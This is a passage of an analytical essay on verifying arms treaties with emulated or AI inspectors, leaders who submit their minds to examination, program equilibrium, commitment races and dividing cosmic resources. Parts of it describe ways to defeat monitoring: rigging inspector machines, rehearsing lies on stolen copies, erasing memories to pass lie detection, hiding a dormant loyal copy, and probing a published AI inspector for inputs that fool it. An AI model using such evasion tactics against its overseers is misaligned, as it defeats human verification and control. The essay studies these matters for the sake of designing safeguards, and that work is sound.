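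The parties could order more machines than they need, choose some at random and take them apart. If a supplier has rigged 10 machines in 100, examiners who dismantle 30 have about a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it has rigged only one, they have a 70 per cent chance of missing it. The parties could also assign machines to sites by lottery, so that a supplier who had rigged only one could not be sure it would end up anywhere useful.

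The inspected country could also attack the computer, which would be on its territory. If it broke the protection, it could steal an inspector's saved state and practice lies on it, as a thief could with any copied official. Governments would have to choose inspectors who knew none of their own country's secrets and replace the template whenever they suspected a theft, though a successful theft might leave no trace.

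The inspecting states worry that the sensors' pictures are false, and the inspected state worries that the equipment is collecting more than pictures. To address both worries, the inspecting states could supply the cameras and check everything that goes into the program, while the inspected state shields the room against radio signals and checks everything that comes out.

Iraq could not easily have shielded UNSCOM's system, because its relays worked by sending radio signals. A team that watches the feeds on site and publishes one word a day would not need a radio link. The arrangement would still fail if the inspected country tampered with the scene in front of the camera, for instance by building a second, undeclared factory.

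The independent alarm creates a different problem, which is false accusations. If each of 300 sites has one chance in 10,000 of a mistaken alarm on any day, there will be about eleven false accusations a year. A hostile government could also instruct its copies to invent violations. Coe and Vaynman note that deals become harder to sustain as false alarms become more common, because a state that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply. Copying provides a good remedy, since the members could send in a new team that knew nothing of the accusation. If several such teams with different templates found nothing, suspicion would shift to the clan that had raised the alarm.

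### A violation that wins before any penalty falls

In an abstract on arms races over artificial intelligence, Shulman and Armstrong identify a danger that better inspectors may not be able to remove. A state that breaks a nuclear treaty can still be punished afterwards, but one that secretly developed AI systems able to improve themselves rapidly might become strong enough to withstand any sanctions. In the formula, P would then fall to zero and the threshold would rise to 100 per cent.

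Emulations might pose the same danger. Shulman reports that standard economic models suggest an emulation economy could double in size every few weeks or faster. Suppose a treaty holds its members' economies steady, but one member hides an unregulated economy that starts at a twentieth the size of its rival's and doubles every two weeks. After eight weeks the hidden economy would be 80 per cent as large as the rival's, and after ten weeks it would be 60 per cent larger.

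Growth on that scale would need power stations, factories and a lot of hardware, and inspectors would almost certainly notice them within ten weeks. Secret research is harder to catch, since a small group of emulations could work at high speed in a single building and produce a weapon or a better design for emulations. Shulman and Armstrong make the same point about AI development, which needs only skilled researchers and computers, while nuclear weapons need rare materials and large plants. They expect that verifying an AI treaty would take extremely intrusive monitoring of researchers and computers.

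One reply draws on Coe and Vaynman's proof, which depends on the monitoring state learning of a violation early enough to respond as it would have without a treaty, not on the size of the later penalty. Inspectors who were always present might catch a banned project on its first day, before the cheat had gained anything worth keeping. The members could also agree in advance that they may shut down the site at once if a second team confirms an alarm.

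Such a treaty depends heavily on fast inspections and complete coverage. A team that publishes one verdict a day is quick enough for a project that takes a month. If emulations could finish the project in an afternoon, the inspectors would have to run just as fast and have the power to stop the work themselves, which would make them more like police. Undeclared sites are also a problem, because a joint team can inspect only the places it can enter. The protocol looks strongest for technologies that need large, visible plants or a long time to develop. Even for these, it would persuade only governments that already prefer a deal to a race.

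Shulman and Armstrong mention another way out. Early AI systems might give some powers a decisive advantage that they could use to enforce safety rules, though this would no longer be a treaty among equals.

### Existing checks that reveal only the answer

Governments have already used simple devices to check compliance without learning much else. Coe and Vaynman report that, while negotiating the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but later concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. It then devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a Soviet plant was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Both sides came to regard the remaining risk as mild, and they signed the treaty.

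Information barriers for nuclear warheads work similarly. A detector measures the radiation from a sealed container, a computer compares the reading with the expected one, and the inspectors see only a green or a red light. The owner has to trust that the equipment does not store the measurements, and the inspectors have to trust that the owner has not rigged it to show green. Both sides would have the same worries about the machine that ran a team of emulated inspectors.

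These devices are much simpler than a mind and therefore much easier to examine, but each can check only what its engineers designed it to check. An emulated inspector could judge whether a laboratory's notes make sense as vaccine research or whether an accountant's explanation sounds false. The protocol would be most useful for technologies whose peaceful and military uses look alike, because a sensor has nothing definite to measure in those cases.

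Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose something close to Shulman's design for much smaller problems. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, they suggest that an AI model could act as a trusted third party between people who do not want to share their data. In their simplest example, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. They agree on a model, a question and the only permitted answers, "first" and "second". The model must keep no memory of what it reads, and both millionaires must be able to check that the right model is running under the agreed limits. These conditions closely match Shulman's resets, short messages and open program.

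Shumailov and colleagues admit that their guarantees are weaker than mathematical proofs in cryptography, and that secure hardware can leak information through side channels such as the time a computation takes. They also found that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips for running AI models had no built-in way to ensure that earlier data was erased, so operators had to isolate the chips and switch them off and on. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) develops a related system that runs models on secure hardware and gives several parties hard-to-forge evidence of the computation.

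Unlike an emulated inspector, an AI inspector requires no brain scan, and since every party can examine the same model, the team does not need an inspector from each country. But governments would find its character harder to judge than that of an official they have known for thirty years. Publishing the model also helps cheats, who can search in private for inputs that fool it, as a thief could with a stolen emulation. The report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes any use of AI in verification conditional on the systems being competent, trustworthy and robust to adversaries.

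Most current proposals for treaties on AI therefore rely on people and hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs that use more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval for runs above 10²², and ban groups of more than about 16 top-end chips outside monitored sites. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips, interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds security cameras and checks of building plans for hidden rooms, a method the International Atomic Energy Agency uses at nuclear plants.

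All of these would expose some secrets. Daley warns that even a series of narrow reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images and data on power use, or analysed them years later with better tools. He wants monitoring systems to have "filterability", meaning that the inspected country can check what the systems collected, kept and passed on. He adds that nobody has shown this is possible against a determined state. So far, researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six small verification tasks.

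Daley also recommends joint tests before governments take fixed positions, as scientists did over two decades while developing the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban. Emulated inspectors would suit such tests. Each government could hide a secret at a mock site, let its rival's copies inspect the site under the full protocol, and see whether the rival could work out the secret from what the copies published.

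## The case for leaders who let rivals inspect their minds

Inspectors in a factory can find out what a state is doing today, but not what its government will do in five years. A president who plans to break a treaty once his scientists have finished a new weapon may have nothing illegal to hide yet. His rivals would want to know what he intends, and some assurance that he won't change his mind. In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that digital minds might be able to offer both, so treaties that now fail for lack of trust could succeed.

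### Why states find it hard to promise

According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), people make a commitment when they bind themselves to a course of action that they cannot abandon, or can abandon only at a loss. The commitment is credible when others believe they will follow through. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by limiting their own options. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who knows this may decide an attack is not worth the losses.

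Within a country, people can bind themselves by contract. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a game theory paper, treats a contract as a conditional commitment, in which each side promises to honour it only if the other does. Shops make a similar commitment when they promise to match any competitor's price. Competitors then gain nothing by undercutting them, so all the shops can charge as much as a monopolist would.

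Contracts work because courts can punish people who break them, but no court can punish a great power. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes how states instead rely on repeated dealings and on linking issues, as in trade talks at the World Trade Organization. A state that cheats on one deal then loses others. But according to *Conditional Recall* (2025), reputation works only if the parties are patient and others can monitor behaviour accurately. It is least useful for treaties on decisive weapons, because a state that cheats and wins the war no longer needs anyone's trust. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) identifies the inability to make credible commitments as a key reason rational parties miss deals that would benefit them all, and political scientists use it to explain some wars.

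### What an emulated leader could offer

An emulated leader could give his rivals better evidence of his intentions than a speech or a signature. If examiners had learned to recognise lying in the activity of simulated neurons, they could ask him whether he planned to break the treaty and check whether he answered honestly. Bostrom thinks lie detection might be easier with human brains and emulations than with artificial minds of arbitrary design, because someone could build an artificial mind with hidden compartments.

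Examiners from rival states could question a copy of the leader instead of the leader himself. They could run the copy in a sealed environment, question it for a week, publish a one-word verdict and delete the copy. They could also show it convincing reports that the rival's defences had failed, and see whether it ordered an attack. A copy that suspected a test might hold back. But the real leader, reading such reports, would also have to wonder whether he was a copy in a test, which would give him a reason to hold back too. He could get around this by arranging a private sign that appears only in his real office, much as a disloyal template could wait for a secret phrase.

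An honest answer today doesn't show what a leader will want when circumstances change. Bostrom suggests that an artificial mind could rewrite itself to keep a promise and then let others read its code. An emulation is harder to read, so it might instead have its motives shaped in public. For example, a leader's rivals could watch while he was trained to value keeping the treaty more than winning a war, and then test copies of him from before and after. Bostrom adds that a state could use a police force of loyal copies to hold its own government to a promise. Like the burnt bridge, both methods remove an option that the leader might later want.

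### The official who arranges to forget

Bostrom first suggests that a treaty could require key officials to confirm, in interviews with reliable lie detection, that they intend to carry out all its terms and know of no violations despite strong efforts to find any. Without the requirement to look for violations, an official could pass by deliberately not learning of any.

A decision maker could beat this test by ordering a violation, telling her subordinates to hide it from her, and then erasing her memory of the order. Bostrom thinks such erasure might become possible in biological brains and might be even easier in machines. For example, operators could save an emulated minister's state, let her order a secret weapons programme and forbid her staff to mention it to her again, and then restore the saved state, all in one morning. That afternoon, she could truthfully tell the examiners that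 she knows of no violation and intends none.

Bostrom's remedy is for a state to commit in advance to regular tests of whether its key officials intend to get around any treaty it has joined or may join later. He calls this a kind of "meta-treaty" because it would make all the others easier to verify. A state might even accept it unilaterally, to become known as a trustworthy partner.

Regular testing can work because the minister intends to cheat for a while before she forgets. If tests come at random, on average λ times an hour, a plot that lasts w hours escapes them all with probability e^(−λw). Her plot lasts about two hours, so one test a day would catch her about 8 per cent of the time, and one an hour about 86 per cent, assuming the tests never miss. A minister running a thousand times faster than a human brain could finish the same plot in about seven seconds. Examiners would have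 to test her every 3.6 seconds on average to catch her 86 per cent of the time, unless the treaty limited her speed. Examiners could also require a joint log of every reset, so that an unexplained gap in her memory would count against her.

But a leader could prepare the evasion before the tests begin. He could set up a secret programme that reports to nobody, erase his memory of it and then sign the agreement to be tested. He would then pass every test honestly. Bostrom writes that "trust can never set foot there again" once someone has had an unguarded moment to prepare, so he thinks the agreement should ideally take effect before any party has had that chance.

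For emulations, this probably means that states would have to agree before the first emulated official takes office, when the technology is still a laboratory project and governments have little reason to negotiate about it. If they missed that chance, they could still question many more people. Shulman's joint inspection teams would observe and test every citizen of the world. This could expose a secret programme, which normally has staff who remember it. But a careful cheat could do without staff by leaving the saved state of a loyal general on a hidden computer, with a timer to start it in ten years. Until then nobody would remember the plan, so interviews could not reveal it.

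### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied what happens when players can fully inspect each other before acting. Their usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two parties do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In the table below, two powers, A and B, decide whether to disarm, and each pair of numbers gives the value of the result to A and then to B.

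| | B disarms | B keeps its weapons |
|---|---|---|
| A disarms | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A keeps its weapons | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B disarms, A gets 4 by keeping its weapons and 3 by disarming. If B keeps its weapons, A gets 1 by keeping its own and 0 by disarming. The same holds for B, so both stay armed and get 1, although each would get 3 if both disarmed.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) changes the game so that each player submits a computer program that chooses for it and can read the other player's program. The paper considers a program that cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. If both powers submit it, both disarm and each gets 3. If A submits something else, B's program keeps B's weapons, and the most A can get is 1. The same holds for B, so neither can gain by replacing only its own program. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.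 J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee had each described a program of this kind in the 1980s.

The players meet only once and need no court. Cooperation is safe because each player has handed its decision to a program the other can read, so neither can defect without the other's program responding. An emulated leader would do something similar by altering himself in public and letting his rival inspect the result.

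### Cooperation without an exact match

Requiring identical texts is a serious weakness. A program that differs only by an added comment would fail the comparison, as Critch (2016) observes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Two leaders with different brains would never match. If both powers used copies of one person, the texts could match, but few governments would accept a rival's citizen as head of state.

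*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced matching with proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, by reading the other program, that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate, rather than waiting for each other forever, because of Löb's theorem in mathematical logic. Under this theorem, if a suitable formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself.

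If there were a proof that both programs will cooperate, each program would have a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate. The formal system can prove this implication from the text of the two programs alone. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that both cooperate, and each program will find a proof if it searches long enough. FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages.

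FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, so it misses the extra gain from defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take that gain. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program would cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. A rival that behaved like PrudentBot would therefore not disarm in response to a state that disarmed unconditionally, but it could still reach a deal with a state that would disarm only if its rival did.

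Simulation is an alternative to proof. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates outright with some small probability, and otherwise simulates how the other program would act against it and copies the result. The occasional outright cooperation stops two such programs from simulating each other forever, and every earlier step in the chain of simulations copies it, so the two always cooperate. If the probability is 5 per cent, a program that always keeps its weapons gets an average of 1.15 against this program, well below the 3 it would get by disarming. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, add that simulation treats two programs alike if they act alike, even if their code differs.

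### Why a brain is harder to read

Tennenholtz's program fits on one line, and he knew what each part was for. Brains were not designed, so even a complete list of an emulation's neurons and connections would give examiners no specification from which to prove that it would keep a treaty. They could more easily test copies of the leader in staged situations, which favours simulation over proof.

The examiners would then have a test record but no guarantee. If betrayal gave the disarmed power a payoff of −1,000 instead of 0, disarming would be worthwhile only if the other leader's chance of betrayal were below about 0.2 per cent. By the 3/n rule, examiners would need roughly 1,500 trials without a betrayal to support a figure that low.

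To cooperate, rivals may need to know much less than everything about each other's minds. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and colleagues let each player's policy see only one number, which measures how different the two policies are. In one example, each player picks a threshold, and its policy cooperates if the measured difference is no higher than that threshold. The measurement includes a random error between 0 and 1. With the payoffs in the table, if both players choose a threshold of 1, they always cooperate and get 3. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.5, it always defects, but the measured difference rises, so the other player cooperates only half the time and the defector's average payoff falls to 2.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure, one number can support every cooperative outcome that full transparency can.

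If two rival leaders were emulations, a joint panel could put copies of both through the same thousand dilemmas and publish only how often their decisions differed. But that score would have to measure their decisions about the treaty, since two leaders might agree about almost everything and still differ on whether to launch a surprise attack.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, tested intermediate cases, in which each program has only partial information about the other. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency made more cooperation sustainable. They also count constitutions and company bylaws as programs, but reading an institution's rules doesn't always let one predict its behaviour. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, found formal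 designs that cooperate with each other when one would expect them to defect, and others that defect when one would expect them to cooperate, even though they can fully read each other's procedures.

Examination also carries a risk for the leader. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), Kovařík and colleagues found in 2023 that letting agents simulate each other can make them worse off by enabling new threats. An examiner could try out threats on a copy of a rival leader, just as a thief could try out lies on a stolen copy of an official. The sealed environment would therefore have to hide both the copy's answers and its secrets from the examiner's government.

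### Whoever commits first

Anyone who can make a credible promise can also make a credible threat. In Bostrom's example, several parties can gain from a deal that needs all of them, and one publicly binds itself to reject any deal that gives it less than 99 per cent of the gains. If the others believe this, they must accept 1 per cent or get nothing. They could prevent this by binding themselves earlier to refuse blackmail and unfair offers, so that nobody would gain by making any. Moving first would still be an advantage, though the first mover might use it only for protection.

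Program equilibrium has the same problem. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any achievable result that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself if the others tried to punish it. In the disarmament game, A could disarm completely while B disarmed only a third of the time. A would then get an average of 1, the same as with no deal, and B would get about 3.67. If B's program kept B's weapons whenever A's program departed from this arrangement, A could not gain by changing its program.

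Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about the future results of their actions will hurry to commit before others do. Such agents threaten anyone they expect to give in, and give in to threats they believe. Kokotajlo compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other must then swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

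The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives a similar example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a disputed resource. Each can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, so both may be bound before they learn that their demands add up to 120 per cent.

Commitments against bullying can also clash, because the parties may define bullying differently. Kokotajlo mentions two standard definitions of a fair bargain, one by John Nash and one by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky. Nash's solution maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose two powers are dividing 100 units of land, of which the smaller power can use at most 50. Nash's solution gives each power 50 units, while Kalai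 and Smorodinsky's gives about 33 to the smaller power and 67 to the larger. If each power has bound itself to fight for the larger of its two possible shares, their demands total 117 units, and they go to war with both leaders believing that they are only resisting extortion.

### How to avoid the crash

One might reply that people seldom carry out extreme threats, so emulated leaders probably wouldn't either. Kokotajlo answers that minds that can be rewritten could make more devastating commitments and prove them more easily, and that threats and costly fights do occur among humans, especially under anarchy. International politics is anarchic, so the rarity of extreme threats between neighbours is weaker evidence about how states would behave.

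Bostrom hopes the parties will settle on an obvious standard of fairness, a focal point that each expects the others to choose. Equal division is a natural candidate when two powers are alike, but much less so when they differ in size or wealth. He also notes that some people already have an uncompromising temperament that makes threats against them pointless. Choosing such leaders would protect a state from extortion, unless it faced a similar leader who thought he deserved more.

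Timing rules could prevent some accidents. The powers could agree that any alteration of a leader must be announced at least a month before it takes effect and can be withdrawn in the meantime. Two leaders who had each demanded 60 per cent would then learn of the conflict in time to reconsider. They might still compete to confirm first, unless a joint program made all confirmations binding at once.

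The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how parties bargain that leave all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. In one version, the parties bargain as they otherwise would, but agree to honour the result of a simulated war if the talks fail. In another, an agent gives its successor a surrogate goal, a new concern that the successor ranks slightly above the agent's own. For instance, a leader could have himself altered to care slightly more about losing an empty palace than about losing a city. An extortionist would then threaten the palace instead of the city. The leader would concede as much as he would have for the city, but if the talks failed, the extortionist would burn the palace and leave the city alone.

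If conflict did less harm, both sides might demand more, and a party that expected this would refuse to take part. The Center lists this among its open problems, along with the risk that parties will insist on incompatible improvements. Surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments, so they would need to come early, like Bostrom's agreement on testing.

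The risk also depends on what the leaders commit to. If two leaders each promise to disarm only if the other demonstrably will, and their examiners cannot confirm it, both stay armed, as they would have without a treaty. If each has vowed to fight unless he gets 60 per cent of what is in dispute, they go to war. A treaty could therefore let examiners certify promises to keep its terms but forbid them to certify threats. A leader could still publish his altered mind to back a threat, but his rivals would have less reason to believe a demonstration that their own examiners had not supervised.

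Bostrom doubts that hard bargaining would long delay an agreement the parties would eventually reach, but he expects it to affect who gets what. If they never agree, he thinks fighting might follow. Either one side would then win and form a singleton, or the conflict might never end.

### Does an inspected leader bind the state?

Tennenholtz's players submit a program that makes the decision, but a government can still replace its leader after he has been inspected. *Conditional Recall* makes the same point about software, where someone may change the code after the inspection.

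The simplest way for a state to cheat would be to save a copy of its leader's mind, let him go through the public alteration, and restore the earlier version when the treaty became inconvenient. Rivals could demand that the state destroy every earlier snapshot, but copying a file leaves no mark on the original, so no state could prove that it had kept none. Rivals would instead have to make sure that an unaltered copy could not govern. For example, the army's computers could refuse orders from any mind whose fingerprint, a short number calculated from the whole file, did not match the one the examiners had approved. The fingerprint would change whenever the leader learned anything, so he would have to be either reset regularly to the approved state or examined again.

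This moves the commitment from the leader to the people and machines that carry out his orders. If humans staffed the army, they might obey the restored backup or overthrow the altered leader for putting the treaty above the country. An army of copies would be easier to assess, because examiners could test whether its template would refuse an order to break the treaty. Inspecting one leader would then mean inspecting his army, his guards and the computers that ran them, and most states would find that far harder to accept.

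Successors raise the same problem even when nobody cheats. An elected president leaves after a few years, and his successor has made no promise under examination. A treaty could require every new leader to pass the same tests, or undergo the same alteration, before taking office. Voters could then not elect someone who wanted to leave the treaty, and foreign examiners would have a say in who could govern.

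## The case for dividing cosmic resources among several powers

Inspectors and examined leaders could make a promise easier to believe, but rivals also need terms that each prefers to fighting. The largest prize they could fight over is the matter and energy beyond Earth. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, estimates that an advanced civilization might aim for about 10¹⁰ stars in our galaxy and about 10²² in the reachable universe. A millionth of the larger figure is still 10¹⁶ stars, or a million galaxies' worth. A power that would be content with a small share has little reason to risk it in a war for the rest.

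### A sure share or a gamble

Bostrom makes this argument in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*. He expects agents who could be satisfied with a limited amount of resources to prefer a treaty that guarantees them a share of the future over a winner-takes-all struggle that might leave them with nothing.

Suppose a power would be fully content with 1 per cent of the reachable stars, and half as content with half of that. For this power, an even chance of winning everything is worth no more than a guaranteed 0.5 per cent. Two such powers could take 1 per cent each and would have no reason to fight over the other 98 per cent.

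Other powers might want as much as they could get. A government that wanted to create as many happy people as possible would value a second galaxy as highly as the first. With even odds of victory and no losses from war, it would insist on at least half, but it could still make a deal with the easily satisfied power, because that power would accept 0.5 per cent. The two might also want different regions. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the region within a tenth of the reachable distance contains a thousandth of the total volume. A power that mainly wanted room near home could leave nearly everything to its rival.

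If both powers want as many resources as possible, neither will be content with a share, so any bargain between them has to depend on what they would lose in a war.

### Why a deal always exists on paper

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when both would be better off agreeing to the likely result without a war. In his model, A and B dispute a stake worth 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and A loses a and B loses b from the fighting, measured in shares of the stake. War is therefore worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A prefers any share above p − a to fighting, and B prefers any deal that gives A less than p + b. Since a and b are positive, there is always a range of deals that both prefer to war.

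If power A has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war against power B, and the damage from fighting would equal 10 per cent of the stake for A and 15 per cent for B, then war is worth on average 60 per cent of the stake to A and 15 per cent to B. Any division that gives A between 60 and 85 per cent is better for both than war. The range is wider if the powers also dislike gambling, as easily satisfied powers do.

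When two sides disagree about who would win a war, they may not see the range of deals that both would prefer to fighting. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the disputed resources by fighting, each will demand at least 60 per cent, and no division can satisfy both. Fearon argues that rational leaders with the same information would reach the same estimate, so the disagreement must come from private information. States have reasons to exaggerate their strength, and revealing a war plan to prove that strength may ruin the plan.

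Resettable copies could help here. A joint team of emulated officers could read both sides' plans, publish A's chance of victory to the nearest 10 per cent, and forget the rest. Even this estimate could reveal a secret, because an unexpected number would suggest that one side had a hidden weapon.

Powers can go to war even when the bargaining range is wide, and they can stay at peace even when they keep secrets from each other. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

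Emulation might also make war less damaging, which would narrow the range of divisions both sides would accept. Bostrom points out that a retaliatory strike that killed nine-tenths of an aggressor's digital population would hardly deter the aggressor if it could restart them all from backups. If each side's losses from war equalled only 1 per cent of the stake, the share for A that both sides would accept in the example would lie between 69 and 71 per cent.

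An advantage in striking first further narrows the range of divisions that prevent war. Suppose A wins 80 per cent of the time if it attacks first and 60 per cent if B does. A will hold back only if its share is more than 80 per cent minus its costs, and B only if A's share is less than 60 per cent plus B's costs. With the original costs of 10 and 15 per cent, A's share must be between 70 and 75 per cent to prevent war. If the two costs add up to less than 20 per cent, no division prevents it. Backups also help here because a defender whose officials and generals survive as copies hidden in many places loses less when its rival strikes first.

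### When one power is growing faster

The deals above assume that the balance of power stays the same. If a rival is expected to grow stronger, a power may attack it first, as some people in the West urged against the Soviet Union before it had the atomic bomb. Fearon extends his model to show when such a preventive war is rational.

The powers now divide a stake worth 1 in every period, and each values the next period's stake at δ times the present one, where δ is less than 1. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ today and will be p₂ from the next period on. B's cost of war, b, is now measured in periods of holding the whole stake. B attacks at once if

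δp₂ − p₁ > b(1 − δ)².

Suppose A's chance of winning a war is about to rise from 30 to 70 per cent, δ is 0.9 and b is 2. Holding the whole stake forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so an immediate war is worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 to B. If B keeps the peace, A can give it at most the whole of today's stake, worth 1. From the next period on, A will take 90 per cent, the most B will accept without fighting. The remaining 10 per cent a period is worth 0.9 to B today, so peace is worth at most 1.9 to B, and B attacks.

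A much smaller shift would also be enough to make B attack. With the same numbers, B attacks if it expects A's chance to rise above about 36 per cent. If the powers are more patient, with a δ of 0.99, the threshold drops to about 30.3 per cent. Patience often helps people cooperate, but here it makes an attack more likely, because the most A can concede today is smaller relative to what B stands to lose. Powers that cared about resources lasting billions of years would probably be very patient.

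B attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it never expects A to attack. Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have wanted to promise not to press Austria too hard in the Balkans, but everyone could see that a stronger Russia would have no reason to keep the promise. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, but thinks it made Berlin much more willing to risk war.

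Emulation powers could face much faster shifts. Assume for simplicity that a power's chance of winning equals its share of the two powers' combined output. A starts with 30 per cent and doubles its output every four weeks, while B doubles every six. A's share is 46 per cent after twelve weeks, 63 per cent after twenty-four and 77 per cent after thirty-six. If B is going to attack, it has a few months at most. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* similarly argues that Fearon's two problems, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one state develops superintelligence.

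Fearon sees a solution if the faster-growing state can hand over or limit the sources of its new strength. Under the old European practice of "compensation", states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too. In the emulation example, combined output rises from 10 units to 52 after twelve weeks, and A produces 24 of them. If A transferred factories and computers producing 8.4 units, it would return to 30 per cent of the total but still produce 15.6 units, more than five times its starting output. B would keep its old advantage and could respond immediately to a missed transfer. The deal would need inspectors to measure output, but no higher authority. Its main drawback is that A would keep only 30 per cent of any extra growth and so have less reason to grow.

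A credible commitment from either side would also work. A's leader could bind himself to keep his later demands modest. Fearon notes that B has a commitment problem too, since if it could commit itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, its position would not weaken and it would have no need to attack now. An emulated leader might make this commitment by publicly altering his motives, but it would also be a first-mover commitment of the kind that can lead both sides into a war.

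### Who goes first into space

Fearon is sceptical of claims that a disputed good cannot be divided. His argument bears on control of the first expansion into space, which looks indivisible because only one power can go first. States can compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over who should be king of Spain, and Fearon thinks the throne was indivisible only because convention ruled out alternating kings.

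Drawing lots for the first expansion would also be dangerous because the winner might become strong enough to ignore all its other promises, and the loser would know this. Fearon describes the same problem with strategic territory. Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to Stalin in 1939, largely because the Finns thought he would use them to press for more. According to Fearon, such a dispute leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer makes the chances of victory jump.

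Sandberg's calculations suggest how big the jump could be. If two groups start from the same place and can see what each other is doing, the one with more resources can send the same probes to the same stars at higher speed and claim everything. In one of his examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources travels directly to a target 200 light-years away in 240 years. The weaker group can travel at only 55 per cent of light speed and would need 361 years. But if it first spends between 7 and 40 years collecting material from nearby stars, it can overtake its rival and arrive after as little as 214 years.

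The nearby stars are a tiny part of the total resources, but control of them determines who gets the rest, so a power that gave them up in exchange for distant galaxies might lose both. The parties could own the nearby stars jointly, or divide them by direction and open one small sector at a time, so that no single transfer gives one power a decisive advantage.

They would also have time to negotiate. Sandberg shows that delaying a launch is worthwhile if the wait allows a ship fast enough to make up the lost time. Over a billion light-years, going faster by one billionth of the speed of light makes up for a year's delay. But a weaker group that expects to lose an open race has a reason to launch early and in secret.

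### Burning the cosmic commons

Without an agreement, competition could also use up much of what the powers are competing for. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson models a wave of settlement in which ships land at stars, build colonies and send out new ships. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so the first to arrive gets it.

Colonies use their resources differently, and those that stay to enjoy their star fall behind. After many generations, the frontier consists only of descendants of settlers whose choices kept them in front. Suppose one of these colonies can launch enough ships for two, on average, to survive and found colonies of their own. It could instead launch a little earlier with fewer ships, still have at least one survive on average, and pull ahead. As long as any colony has resources to spare, some lineage will trade them for speed. The process stops when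 each colony launches just enough ships for one to survive on average, with no resources left for anything else.

Hanson also finds that the front-runners would put enormous resources into tougher ships. If the risk of destruction per light-year is constant, making ships twice as resistant cuts the number needed for one to arrive to the square root of the original number. If a trillion ordinary ships were needed, a million ships twice as tough would be enough, or a thousand ships four times as tough.

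Settlers who fall behind keep their ancestors' values, so they hurry to catch up with the frontier instead of building lasting societies. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Much matter would remain, but only because it could not support growth fast enough to interest the settlers.

If the powers agreed on a slower pace and could enforce it, they would save the extra resources needed to travel faster. Hanson gives no figure for this saving, but Sandberg's formulas allow a rough calculation. If engines turn matter completely into energy, both to launch the ship and to stop it, delivering one kilogram at a fraction β of light speed takes 1/(1 − β) kilograms at the start.

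| Speed (fraction of light speed) | Starting mass per kilogram delivered | Years to travel 1,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 kg | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 kg | 1,111 |
| 0.99 | 100 kg | 1,010 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 kg | 1,001 |

An agreement to travel at 0.9 instead of 0.99 of light speed would cut the mass used by 90 per cent and delay the settlers' arrival by about a century. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 would use another 900 kilograms per kilogram delivered and get them there nine years sooner.

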